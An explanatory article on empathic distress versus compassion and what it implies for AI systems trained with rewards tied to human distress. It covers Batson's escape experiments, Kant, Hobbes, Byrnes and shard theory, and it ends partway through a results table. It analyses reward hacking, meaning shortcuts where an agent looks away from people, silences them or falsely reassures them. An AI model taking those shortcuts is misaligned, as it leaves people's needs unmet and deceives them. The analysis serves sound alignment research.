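# Empathic distress and avoidance: when sharing another's suffering leads to escape instead of help

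## Empathic distress, compassion and the ways to end an unpleasant feeling

Empathic distress is the unpleasant, self-focused feeling that a person can have on seeing or hearing someone else suffer. Psychologists distinguish it from compassion, a warm concern for the sufferer, and since at least the 1980s they have asked whether the two feelings lead people to act differently. The question also matters to AI researchers, because some of them hope to make AI systems safe by giving them something like empathy. A system that learned only to lower its own penalty for human suffering might behave quite differently from one that aimed at people's wellbeing.

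A carer alone with a baby that will not stop crying can end her own discomfort in several ways. She can find out what is wrong and fix it, by feeding, changing or holding the baby, or by calling a doctor. She can go into another room and shut the door. She can make the baby stop, for example by shouting until it falls quiet from fright, or by giving it a medicine that makes it drowsy. Or she can tell herself that babies cry and this one is fine, which is easy to believe because it is sometimes true, and after a while the noise bothers her less. All four bring her relief, but only the first addresses the cause of the crying.

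### Four states and their many names

The word "empathy" causes much of the confusion in this field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought it into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into"; until then writers mostly said "sympathy". Singer and Klimecki (2014), in *Empathy and compassion*, define empathy fairly narrowly as the capacity to share another's feelings, joy as well as pain, while knowing that the feelings are the other's. Without that knowledge there is only emotional contagion, which even babies show. One baby may start to cry because another is crying, without knowing which of them is distressed.

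Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, describe two directions in which shared suffering can develop. In empathic distress, the observer also suffers and focuses on their own suffering. In compassion, the observer feels concern for the other person and wants them to be better off. Their diagram places stress, burnout and withdrawal on the path of empathic distress, and love, good health and a wish to help on the path of compassion. The model is a simplification, since a carer can feel both at once or move from one to the other in a single night.

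In the comments beneath Daniel Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson, a social psychologist, and the primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed about whether compassion requires sharing another's pain. De Waal thought emotional resonance was at the core of empathy, making the other's situation partly our own, so that empathy is almost always directed at self and other together. Batson replied that a bystander can feel deep concern for an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing the bystander could share. He accepted that people sometimes come to feel concern through shared feeling, but denied that they must. If Batson is right, a mind could in principle have the concern without the distress that so often comes with it.

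In an experiment on where this concern comes from, Batson and three colleagues had undergraduate women at the University of Kansas read an article about a student volunteer who helped "Kayla" to exercise a badly broken leg. Kayla was a 20-year-old student in one version and a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy in the others. The readers rated the student as the most like themselves but felt the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson concludes that compassion for strangers extends the care that parents have for their young, and that it does not depend on seeing oneself in the other. Self-reports from one campus are limited support for such a broad conclusion, and an injured student may have seemed less helpless than an injured toddler. Still, the result is some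 evidence against the idea that people care about others in proportion to their similarity.

People can also understand suffering without sharing it, through theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Preckel, Kanske and Singer (2018), in *On the interaction of social affect and cognition*, report that people who empathise strongly are not necessarily good at theory of mind, and that in psychopathy this ability stays intact while the tendency to empathise is weaker. De Waal's example was the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who knew very well what his clients wanted. Strong shared distress may even interfere with understanding. Preckel and colleagues describe brain scans in which a region active in sharing pain inhibited another that people use to reason about minds, and this inhibition went with poorer performance on questions about what the other person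 thought. Similarly, an AI system may detect distress in a voice or a sentence very accurately, but that alone does not determine what it will do next.

Older papers use these words differently. In *Distress and empathy* (1987), Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade use "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, tender, warm or softhearted, which is compassion. Their "personal distress" (feeling alarmed, upset, worried or troubled) is empathic distress. Even reviewers who try to clarify the terms are sometimes inconsistent. Klimecki and Singer credited the psychologist Mark Davis with the term "empathic distress" in 2015, but with "personal distress" in *The Compassionate Brain* (2017).

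| Term | Other names for it | The carer with the crying baby |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Emotion matching, "catching" a feeling | Grows tense and miserable without noticing why |
| Empathy | "Feeling as" the other feels (Batson) | Shares the misery and knows that it is the baby's |
| Empathic distress | Personal distress (Batson, Davis, Eisenberg) | Wants to stop feeling like this |
| Compassion | "Empathy" in Batson's papers of the 1980s, later "empathic concern"; "sympathy" (Eisenberg) | Wants the baby to be well |

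### Relief, or the other's good

The last two rows of the table differ in what would satisfy the person. Batson calls a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is the other's welfare, and egoistic if the other's welfare is only a means to something for oneself. Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade interpret empathic distress as producing an egoistic motive like those in the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, in which organisms act to reduce inner tension. Any act that reduces the tension satisfies this motive. Compassion, they argue, seems to aim at reducing the other's need, with the observer's own relief as a by-product.

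The carer may pick the baby up because she cannot stand the noise or because she wants it to be comfortable. She probably does it for both reasons, and nobody watching could tell which motive she had. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when people can get relief without helping, which is why Batson's experiments gave them an easy way to leave. Eric Stocks, another psychologist in the 2009 exchange, said that an unpleasant feeling caught from someone else should lead to helping only when there is no easier way to get rid of it. He also thought it matters how people imagine the other's situation. Imagining how the other feels tends to produce compassion, whereas imagining oneself in the other's place tends to produce a copy of the other's emotion. Batson called the latter a slippery stepping stone, because people can become so absorbed in their own reactions that they lose sight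 of the person in need.

Compassion and the wish to end an unpleasant feeling also lead to different behavior when helping could do harm. Batson cites work by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help had a short-term benefit but, for half of the participants, also risked harming the recipient later. Among those who faced that risk, the people whom the experimenters had led to feel compassion helped less. Someone who only wanted to end a painful scene would have had no reason to hold back over later harm.

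Klimecki and Singer, in *The Compassionate Brain*, include the motive to withdraw in their description of empathic distress. If distress is defined as a feeling that makes people withdraw, the claim that distress leads to avoidance is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Defining empathic distress by the feeling alone is better because it leaves open how often the feeling leads to escape. On that definition, a distressed person may well help, and sometimes helping will be the quickest way to get relief.

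### Shortcuts

A distress signal is anything from which an observer learns that someone else is suffering, such as a cry, a facial expression, a written complaint or a low rating. The observer's distress responds to the signal, which is only evidence of the other person's need. The observer can therefore take shortcuts, which are acts that reduce their own distress without improving the sufferer's condition.

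Looking away means ending one's own contact with the signal, as when the carer shuts the door, a pedestrian crosses the street before reaching a homeless man, or a manager never opens the staff survey. Leaving can also be a way to help. A carer near the end of her patience is right to put the baby down somewhere safe and step outside for a few minutes, because she comes back better able to help. Leaving becomes looking away when the person feels relieved and does not go back.

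An observer can end her own discomfort without leaving by stopping the other person from expressing distress. A hungry baby frightened into silence is still hungry. Adults do this to one another more quietly, as when office workers stop complaining after learning that people who complain lose their shifts.

Soothing appearances means making someone seem better, or feel better for a while, without meeting their need. Giving a hungry baby a dummy does this, though the same dummy helps a baby that only wants to suck. A carer who persuades herself that the baby is fine also belongs here, since she has changed only how the baby seems to her. In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes gives a more disturbing case from his work on brain-like AI. He argues that sympathy gives people some motive to slip a magical anti-depressant, if one existed, into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes.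 He adds that other motives usually win and that most people do not want to do it.

### Reward, proxies and the hope for a caring machine

The same structure appears in machine learning, where no feeling is required. In reinforcement learning, an AI system called the agent takes actions, and the training procedure scores them with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Reinforcement changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Byrnes, who treats the brain as this kind of learner, warns against confusing the reward with things in the world. For example, when a hungry mouse eats cheese, its brain produces reward signals, but the cheese itself is not the reward.

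Designers can rarely measure what they actually want, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with it. Suppose a household robot minds a baby. The baby's need, *n*, can't be measured directly, but a microphone can pick up the baby's apparent distress, *d*. A distress-based reward would then be *r* = −*d* at each moment, and training would favour policies with the highest total reward over time. As long as *d* changes only when *n* does, the robot can raise its reward only by meeting the need. But if some action lowers *d* without changing *n*, such as moving out of the microphone's range, the robot can raise its reward without meeting the need.

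What a system comes to value under such a reward is a separate question, which shard theory tries to answer. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an account of human values, and *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises it with the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Repetition builds a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, in this case when the friend is near. Proponents also apply the theory to artificial agents. *Shard Theory*, an overview by a participant in a research training programme, describes the aim as explaining how the schedule of reinforcement relates to the values that an agent learns. On this account, what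 a carer learns depends heavily on how she has found relief. If she has mostly stopped hearing the crying after picking the baby up, a shard for comforting babies should grow, but if she has mostly stopped hearing it because she shut the door, the same relief should strengthen a habit of shutting doors.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, is a prominent advocate of the idea that empathy could make AI safe. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care for people and not try to control them (Fortune, 2025). He points to mother and baby as the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He was still making the case in Toronto in 2026, though according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our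 mother* he called it only "the best I can do here, so far". His fullest description of the mechanism is in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*. The mother "can't bear the sound of the baby crying", her body rewards her for being nice to the baby, and she "genuinely cares" about it. These tend to occur together in mothers, but the first is empathic distress and the last is compassion, and someone could build a machine that had only the first.

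Others start from how minds represent people. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay that its author calls "pretty speculative", suggests that an empathic AI might be more receptive to human values. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) draw on the neuroscience of empathy to train language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, a property known as self-other overlap. Batson's results give some reason for caution about assuming that likeness leads to care, because his readers felt least for the Kayla who most resembled them. The objection is not decisive, because how similar two people judge themselves to be is different from how similarly a network encodes "I" and "you", and the second could matter even where the first does not.

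## The argument that a reward based on others' distress also rewards ignoring it

The worry about a machine that had a mother's discomfort without her care is that it would have an incentive to end the discomfort in ways that are easier than helping. Philosophers had described parts of this argument long before anyone trained a computer with rewards. Thomas Hobbes described the relief that a giver feels, and Immanuel Kant described people who avoid the sick and the poor to spare themselves pain.

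### Hobbes's sixpence and Kant's sickrooms

Hobbes's friend and biographer Aubrey recounts in *Brief Lives* that a poor and infirm old man asked Hobbes for alms in the Strand, in London, and Hobbes gave him sixpence. Jasper Mayne, a clergyman standing by, asked whether he would have done so without Christ's command. Hobbes said he would. "I was in pain to consider the miserable condition of the old man," he explained, and the alms that gave the man some relief also eased Hobbes.

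Aubrey admired Hobbes's quick replies, and this may have been a retort to a clergyman more than a considered theory of charity. Aubrey also writes that Hobbes looked at the beggar with pity and compassion, so the pain was perhaps only part of what Hobbes felt. But we can't tell from the reply whether Hobbes would still have helped the beggar if turning down a side street had eased his own pain just as well.

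In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says we have a duty to seek out the places where poor people lack the most basic necessities. He says we must not shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to avoid painful feelings that we may be unable to resist. Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, quotes the passage and asks what kind of duty it describes.

Kant argues that we have a duty to take an active part in other people's fate, and that we should cultivate our natural sympathy as a means to that. He denies that we have a duty to feel sadness with others, and compares the involuntary sharing of feelings to catching warmth or a contagious disease. Fahmy thinks many commentators have mistaken the cultivation of sympathy for the whole duty. On her reading, this cultivation begins with resisting the temptation to withdraw from uncomfortable situations. She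 also uses Kant's contrast between sensitivity, which lets a person decide how far to admit a feeling, and sentimentality, which leaves a person at the mercy of other people's emotions. A cunning lawyer, for example, may try to arouse our sympathy for a drunk driver. A sentimental person is therefore easy to move with false signs of suffering and has a reason to avoid real ones. Kant's corrective is a duty that does not depend on the feeling and holds even when visiting someone who is suffering is painful.

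### Sympathy Reward and five ways to switch it off

Byrnes explains the same temptation in terms of reinforcement learning. In *Social drives 1* he proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem issues rewards and punishments when people think about one another, and he sorts its output into four streams. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when our friends and the people we admire seem happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward makes us want those same people to like us and think well of us. The other two concern enemies, and make us enjoy their suffering or want to pick fights with them. Byrnes warns against taking the word "sympathy" too literally, because Sympathy Reward motivates people to ignore suffering as well as to reduce it.

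Byrnes lists five ways the reward can fail when someone is suffering. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may look at the sufferer without seeing a person, for example by attending to a deformity instead of the face or by thinking of the other as a kind of automaton. If the observer sees the sufferer as an enemy, the reward changes sign and the suffering seems good. If the sufferer seems unimportant, the reward fires more weakly, because in his theory the observer's bodily arousal on seeing someone multiplies the sympathy. Finally, the observer may wrongly feel that the other person is doing well.

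All five happen in the observer's mind. Inattention and false belief reduce the distress that the observer perceives, while dehumanising or belittling the sufferer reduces how much the perceived distress hurts the observer. The list leaves out silencing the sufferer because that acts on the sufferer. But silencing easily leads to the false belief that all is well, since it is hard to tell a person who has stopped complaining from one who has nothing to complain about.

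Byrnes's central claim is that people are motivated to bring these failures about. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, so people tend to favor thoughts that relieve the unpleasantness over thoughts that prolong it. The easiest way to get relief is to look away and think about something else. But motivated reasoning can also lead people to see the sufferer as an enemy, as less than a person or as unimportant, or to believe that he is actually fine. Byrnes thinks all of these happen in practice. Since he expects people to ignore suffering, he is puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend.

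Some of the evidence for the enemy mechanism comes from *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay that disagrees with Byrnes elsewhere. It describes a brain-recording study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups at first responded empathically to members of either side, but then their response to the other side fell while their response to their own side grew. That fits Byrnes's picture of a sympathy that starts and is then switched off, but it does not show why the response fell. The adolescents may have been escaping a bad feeling, or they may have learned to dislike the other side.

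The circuit is a hypothesis. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested laboratory tests of some related ideas, such as those about guilt and admiration, Byrnes answered that he could imagine such an experiment coming out either way and would find either result very easy to explain. He preferred to judge a theory by how well it fits with neuroscience, evolution and everyday life. If a theory can explain either result, any one experiment gives it little support. However, the incentive argument depends on very little of the neuroscience. It requires only that an observer feel something unpleasant that depends on how another person seems to be doing.

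### What a shortcut is worth

A small example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A man hears his flatmate weeping through the wall after losing his job. On a scale of distress the weeping registers as 8, and it will go on for ten evenings. The man's penalty each evening is the distress he perceives times a weight *w*, which stands for how much it bothers him, and *w* is 0.5. His total over the ten evenings is therefore

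total = −(cost of what he does) − *w* × (perceived distress, summed over the evenings).

If he does nothing, the total is −0.5 × 8 × 10 = −40. He can help by sitting down with the flatmate, sorting out the unpaid bills and finding him some work, which ends the distress at once but subtracts 12 for time and effort. He can avoid seeing the distress by going out every evening, which subtracts 3. He can silence the signal by complaining that the noise keeps him awake, which subtracts 2 and leads the flatmate to cry into a pillow. Or he can look in and say that everything will work out, which subtracts 1 and lowers the perceived distress to 2.

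| What the man does | Cost | Distress he perceives afterwards | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 1 | The flatmate's trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | −40 | −80 | Remains |
| Helps | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | Ends |
| Looks away | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | Remains |
| Silences him | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Remains |
| Reassures him falsely | 1 | 2 | −11 | −21 | Remains |

Helping is much better for the man than doing nothing, which is the good effect people hope empathy will have. But all three shortcuts are even better for him than helping. Silencing the flatmate is best for him, and it may well leave the flatmate, who now also has to hide his misery, worse off than before.

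Doubling the weight to 1 makes the man twice as sensitive to distress. False reassurance then totals −21, which is worse than helping, because it leaves some distress, which now counts double. Looking away and silencing still total −3 and −2, because he perceives no distress in either case.

Write *C* for the cost of helping, *c* for the cost of the shortcut and *S* for the distress that the man still perceives after the shortcut, summed over time. Helping totals −*C* and the shortcut totals −*c* − *wS*. Helping wins if −*C* is greater than −*c* − *wS*, and therefore if

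*C* < *c* + *wS*.

For false reassurance, *S* is 20 and the condition becomes 12 < 1 + 20*w*, which holds once *w* exceeds 0.55. For silencing, *S* is 0 and the condition is 12 < 2, which is false whatever the value of *w*. Making the observer more sensitive therefore can't fix an easy shortcut that brings the signal to zero. A designer would have to make the shortcut harder, make helping easier, or ensure that some of the distress still reaches the observer.

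Even a little distress can be enough to make helping the better choice. Suppose that the man who goes out every evening still thinks about his flatmate, so that 1 point of distress reaches him each time. Looking away then totals −8 at a weight of 0.5 and −13 at a weight of 1, and the more sensitive man stays at home and helps. The choice also depends on how many evenings he considers. If silencing the flatmate worked for only one evening at a time, the man would lose 2 points on each of ten evenings, or 20 in all, and helping would be better because it loses only 12. If he considered only the first two or three evenings, he would still prefer to silence him.

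The table also assumes that the distress stops as soon as the man starts to help. In practice, help usually takes a while, and the helper sees the suffering up close in the meantime. Suppose that the effort alone subtracts 4 and that the flatmate's distress stays at 8 for the two evenings the help takes. With *w* at 0.5, the exposure subtracts another 8 and the total is −12, as before. With *w* at 1, it subtracts 16 and the total falls to −20, while looking away still totals −3. On these assumptions, a more sensitive observer has even more reason to leave, which is roughly the situation Kant had in mind when he wrote about sickrooms.

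These results depend on the costs. If the flatmate needed only a cup of tea and half an hour's talk, at a cost of 1.5, helping would score higher than every shortcut in the table, and a purely self-interested man would help. Batson's easy-escape experiments change the cost of leaving. A table of incentives cannot show how often real people take the shortcuts, or whether they decide by adding up rewards and costs.

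### The spider and the closed eyes

The man's penalty so far depends on what he hears, but people also lie awake over a sick friend who lives a thousand miles away. Byrnes explains the difference in *Social drives 1* using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a brain that punishes its owner when a big spider is in view, because the genome can specify a detector for that. It could not build a detector for merely having reason to think a big spider is nearby, which resembles seeing one only in the ideas it calls up.

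If the punishment comes only from the detector, the resemblance between visible and hidden spiders helps for a while at most. Someone who has learned to fear visible spiders may at first be wary of hidden ones too. But no punishment ever follows when the spider is out of sight, so a brain that keeps learning will stop fearing hidden spiders, and closing one's eyes will then end the fear. Byrnes proposes that brains avoid this because a learned predictor operates before the reward. The predictor learns from cases in which the spider is visible, but it also responds to the thought of a hidden one, and its response triggers a real punishment, so closing one's eyes brings no relief.

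Byrnes thinks that, by the same mechanism, believing a friend is suffering hurts even when the friend is far away. So in the example, simply looking away doesn't work. If the man goes out every evening but still believes his flatmate's misery is at 6, going out totals −3 − 0.5 × 6 × 10 = −33, which is much worse than helping. Silencing the flatmate also fails if the man remembers why the flat has gone quiet.

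But the man's belief can change without any change in the flatmate. He can fill his evenings with things that keep the subject out of his mind, and a belief he isn't thinking about does not hurt him. Or he can persuade himself that the worst is over because he heard no crying on Tuesday and the flatmate laughed at something on the radio. This motivated reasoning takes little effort and brings the perceived distress down to 0. Silencing the flatmate makes it easier, because the man then takes the quiet evenings as evidence. A reward that responds to beliefs therefore prevents the simplest shortcut but still rewards self-deception.

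The equivalent in a machine would be a reward based on an estimate of someone's wellbeing, drawn from everything the machine knows, instead of on the sound from a microphone. The machine could then no longer improve its reward by moving out of the microphone's range. Whether it could deceive itself would depend on its design. If the part that forms beliefs learns only from whether its predictions come true, and never from the reward, the system has no direct way to make itself believe what is convenient. It can still choose where to look, though, and it can influence people so that they give misleading evidence.

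### Whether a learner wants the reward at all

In the table, the man compares totals and picks the highest. Alex Turner, one of the two proposers of shard theory, objects to thinking about trained systems this way in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but that this doesn't imply the trained system wants reward or searches for the easiest way to get it. If the man has always found relief by going in to help, as the carer has mostly found it by picking the baby up, he may have come to care whether the flatmate is all right. He would then not think to calculate the value of a night out, and might find the idea repellent if he did. Similarly, plenty of people who know that cocaine would feel good have no wish to try it.

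This is a strong reply, but its strength depends on how often the learner tries the shortcut. One standard learning rule, the policy gradient, keeps a score for each act, turns higher scores into higher probabilities, and adjusts the scores after each trial to raise the expected total. Suppose the man chooses only between helping (total −12) and looking away (total −3), and looks away with probability *p*. The average push on the score for looking away is then *p*(1 − *p*) × 9, where 9 is the difference between the two totals. The push is 0.81 if he looks away one time in ten, and about 0.09 if he does so one time in a hundred. If he never looks away, the rule does not push him towards it, however much higher the total would be.

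However, the push toward looking away is never negative, so he becomes more likely to look away as long as he occasionally tries it and the training continues. The change is slow when he rarely tries it, because a shortcut he tries a tenth as often takes roughly ten times as many rounds to become his usual choice. Turner's reply therefore works best for a learner that starts out helping, seldom looks away, and stops learning before the rare exceptions add up. It would work for longer in a learner that understood its own training, since the man might refuse a first night out because he could see where the habit would lead.

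People meet these conditions poorly. *Social drives 1* describes human desires as open to revision throughout life, and Byrnes holds that a desire lasts only if it captures a real and persistent pattern in the reward. Someone who expects to like an activity but finds it miserable every time soon gives it up. The desire to help would last, since helping does bring relief. But looking away also brings relief, so a desire to look away can develop as well. Exploring also takes very little effort for a mind that can reward itself by thinking, because the man can try out the thought "he's probably fine" in a second.

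Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) used simulated agents to study how behaviour taught by a caregiver can persist after the caregiver's feedback stops. The feedback trained an internal reward model, which kept producing rewards in the caregiver's absence, and they found that this prevented the agents from unlearning what they had been taught. This supports Byrnes's view that a learned value needs a continuing reward if the learner goes on learning. They also found that incomplete internalisation led to something like reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. An internal stand-in for the caregiver can therefore have gaps that the agent exploits.

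An AI system may fit Turner's conditions better than a person does, because its developers can choose when to stop its training. How often it tries a shortcut during training depends on the shortcut. A language model learns from human writing, in which people often tell each other that everything will be all right, so it is likely to try false reassurance early and often. It might never try more elaborate ways of silencing people.

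### Whether empathy comes free

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* offers a more hopeful account of where a reward based on others' distress could come from. A brain, or an AI system of a similar design, cannot experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model that predicts how good or bad a situation will be from the system's internal description of it. Storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for everyone else, would be wasteful, so the system probably describes "I burn my hand" and "she burns her hand" in similar ways. A reward model that has learned from one's own burns will then predict something bad when another person gets burned. Millidge calls this proto-empathy and thinks it can arise even in an agent with purely selfish rewards.

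The account predicts that empathy comes in degrees, is stronger towards those who resemble the observer, and exists in many animals. Millidge mentions rats that would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. He is less definite about the effect of scale, since more capable systems might extend empathy more widely or draw finer distinctions between themselves and others.

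The idea of someone in pain can make one predict something bad without any sight or sound of them, so looking away does not necessarily end the distress. A spider likewise stays frightening when one's eyes are shut, because one still believes it is there. This partly answers the argument that a reward based on others' distress also rewards ignoring it. But a person who responds to another's pain as if it were their own may still not deal with its cause. Some people with toothache take painkillers for weeks to put off going to the dentist.

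Byrnes's reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, questions whether the proto-empathy would last. He gives the example of tofu and feta, which may look alike, though people can easily like one and dislike the other. In the same way, a learner that keeps getting feedback will learn to distinguish someone else's distress from its own. Suppose that seeing someone else's burn first makes a learner predict a reward of −4, as if it were about to be burned, and that nothing then happens to it. If each such occasion corrects a tenth of the error, the prediction shrinks to −4 × 0.9²⁰, or about −0.5, after 20 occasions. On this view, lasting human sympathy requires an innate reward that actually punishes people when others suffer.

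The disagreement depends on whether the system keeps learning. Proto-empathy can last if the system stops learning before it has seen many people in pain without being harmed itself. It can also last where others' pain regularly does bring trouble, as it may for a small child whose parents are ill. Millidge accepts that people learn to suppress empathy for outsiders, so he does not claim that empathy is fixed.

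The shortcuts remain whether Byrnes or Millidge is right about the learning. If Byrnes is right, a system with only proto-empathy gradually becomes indifferent, with no reason to help or to hide from the suffering. To get any concern, designers would have to add a lasting penalty for others' distress, and the condition derived above would apply to that penalty. If Millidge is right, the penalty arises without designers adding it, and the same condition applies.

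### Why anyone keeps looking

The man in the example often does go in and help. Byrnes answers his own puzzle in *Social drives 1* by arguing that Sympathy Reward does not act alone. Approval Reward helps keep people attending to a suffering friend, because it is pleasant to imagine oneself as an obviously compassionate person whom others would admire. Anxiety also helps by drawing attention back to the thing one would rather not think about. Byrnes adds love and a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them.

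With anxious attention, the shortcut still lets some distress through, which gives a more sensitive man a reason to help. Approval rewards helping directly. In the example, approval would have to be worth more than 10 to the man before he did better by helping than by silencing, unless the shame of silencing someone made up the difference. That seems possible for many people, who would feel ashamed for months after telling a weeping man to keep quiet. Byrnes also suggests that approval can work in private, because someone who is certain that nobody will find out may still feel a little of what they would feel if discovery were possible.

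Relief alone gives nobody a reason to seek out a person in need. The most the man can score by ending his flatmate's distress is 0, which he would also have scored if he had never shared a flat. Yet people often feel better after helping than they did before they learned of the problem, and Byrnes attributes the difference to approval. Approval may be part of why some people volunteer in hospices when they could easily stay away.

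Approval is also a flawed counterweight, and Byrnes describes how the wish to avoid blame can lead people to look away. The writer Jai gave the tongue-in-cheek name "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" to the observation that people who get involved with a problem are blamed for not solving it completely, while people who never went near it are not. Byrnes's explanation is that we judge whether others care about us by watching how they treat someone who is suffering. If Alice is abroad and has not heard about Bob's troubles, nobody learns anything about her from her failure to help. If she meets him, does a little and leaves, she looks callous. She can avoid blame either by helping a great deal or by making sure that she never meets Bob.

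Onlookers also judge by what they can see. Byrnes notes that Alice will get credit even if she fails to solve a problem, as long as she visibly tries her hardest and sobs on live television that she could do no more. So approval can encourage either real help or a convincing display, depending on how well the onlookers understand what the sufferer needs.

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward also usually outweighs sympathy when sympathy would favor more sinister ways of making people seem happy. Besides the secret anti-depressant, his examples include putting unhappy people into an Experience Machine (an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions) against their wishes and, historically, giving them lobotomies. If he is right, sympathy in humans is tolerable partly because Approval Reward restrains it, and a machine with only sympathy would lack that restraint.

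Developers could try to add the missing part by training the system on human approval as well as signs of distress. The system would then have a reason not to be caught silencing people, but only while people kept giving approval and could find out what it had done. Approval can also differ from what people need. The flatmate himself might warmly thank the man for saying that everything would work out.

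## Experiments that let people escape instead of helping

In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas tested whether people who help want to benefit the other person or only to relieve their own distress. They showed people someone in pain, let some viewers leave, required the others to keep watching, and counted how many in each group offered to help.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the reasoning with a story about an office. Suzie, who loves music, becomes unusually attentive to her wealthy colleague Frank, who wonders whether she is interested in him or only wants him to take her to a concert. Then Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her earlier behaviour fitted either motive, but once she could go to the concert without Frank, her choice showed which one she had. An easy escape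 separates the motives for helping in the same way, because leaving relieves a person's own distress but not the suffering of the person in need.

Many psychologists thought that compassion was an unpleasant feeling and that people help to get rid of it. Batson and Shaw call this explanation aversive-arousal reduction. If it is right, making it easy to leave should reduce helping among compassionate people as well as distressed ones. Batson's own empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts that this should reduce helping only among people who feel little compassion. Both theories make the same prediction about those people, so the dispute depends on what compassionate people do when they can easily leave.

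### Elaine and the electric shocks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the first experiment, which Batson, Duncan and colleagues published in 1981. Forty-four women students watched another student, Elaine, on what they believed was closed-circuit television. They were actually watching a recording of a scripted scene, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. In the recording, she tried to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, which she clearly found very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she told Martha, the assistant, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive even to mild shocks. Martha suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would.

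The experimenters told half of the women that if they refused to help, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the rest that they could leave. In the condition derived earlier, *C* < *c* + *wS*, *S* is the distress that still reaches someone who does not help. *S* was large for the women who would have to stay and probably small for those who could leave.

The experimenters also gave each woman a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either very similar to the woman's own, which the experimenters had collected weeks before, or very different. Earlier research had found that people react more strongly to the pain of someone similar to them, so Batson's team expected the women to feel more compassion for Elaine when her answers resembled their own.

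Each of the four groups had 11 women. When Elaine was dissimilar, 2 women who could leave agreed to trade places with her (18%), compared with 7 who had to stay (64%). When Elaine was similar, 10 who could leave agreed (91%), as did 9 who had to stay (82%).

The difference between 2 and 7 women is weak evidence. If an exit made no difference to women who saw a dissimilar Elaine, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. The evidence is much stronger for the prediction of one low group and three high ones. Two of the 11 women in one group helped, compared with 26 of the 33 in the other three, and a count that low in that one group would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. But the claim that an exit makes no difference to compassionate people rests on only 22 women, too few to rule out that an exit reduces their helping by 20 percentage points.

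Similarity is also an awkward way to arouse compassion, because it could make people like Elaine more or think that they might have been in her chair. Batson's own Kayla study casts some doubt on the link between similarity and compassion.

A second experiment, with 48 women, instead used a placebo to raise or lower compassion. The experimenters presented it as a drug with a side effect. Some women expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, and others expected it to make them uneasy. All the women then watched Elaine, which tends to arouse both tenderness and distress. Those who expected warmth could attribute their tenderness to the drug and see distress as their reaction to Elaine, while those who expected uneasiness could attribute their distress to the drug and see tenderness as their reaction to her.

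Among the women who believed their reaction was distress, 33% agreed to trade places when they could leave and 75% when they had to stay. Among those who believed it was compassion, 83% agreed when they could leave and 58% when they had to stay. Aversive-arousal reduction predicts more helping when people have to stay, so the drop from 83% to 58% runs against it, but the drop amounts to three women and may well be chance. The experiment deals with the objection about similarity, though it changed what the women believed about their feelings and perhaps not the feelings themselves.

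### Carol's lecture notes, and a more painful way to help

Toi and Batson (1982) replaced the shocks with a more ordinary need. They had 84 women students listen to a radio-style interview with Carol, a student who had broken her legs in a car accident. According to the encyclopedia article *Empathy altruism*, Carol had fallen far behind in her work and might have to drop out. The listeners could help by going over lecture notes with her. Before the tape began, the experimenters asked some listeners to imagine how Carol felt and others to attend objectively to the information.

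Escape here meant not having to see Carol after refusing to help her. Some listeners learned that she would soon be back in their own class, and others that she would be studying at home. Among the objective listeners, 76% offered to help if she was coming to class and 33% if she was staying at home. Among those who had imagined her feelings, the figures were 81% and 71%.

The three experiments produced similar patterns, and adding them together gives larger groups.

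| Experiment | Less compassion, easy escape | Less compassion, difficult escape | More compassion, easy escape | More compassion, difficult escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, similar or dissimilar | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Elaine, with a placebo | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
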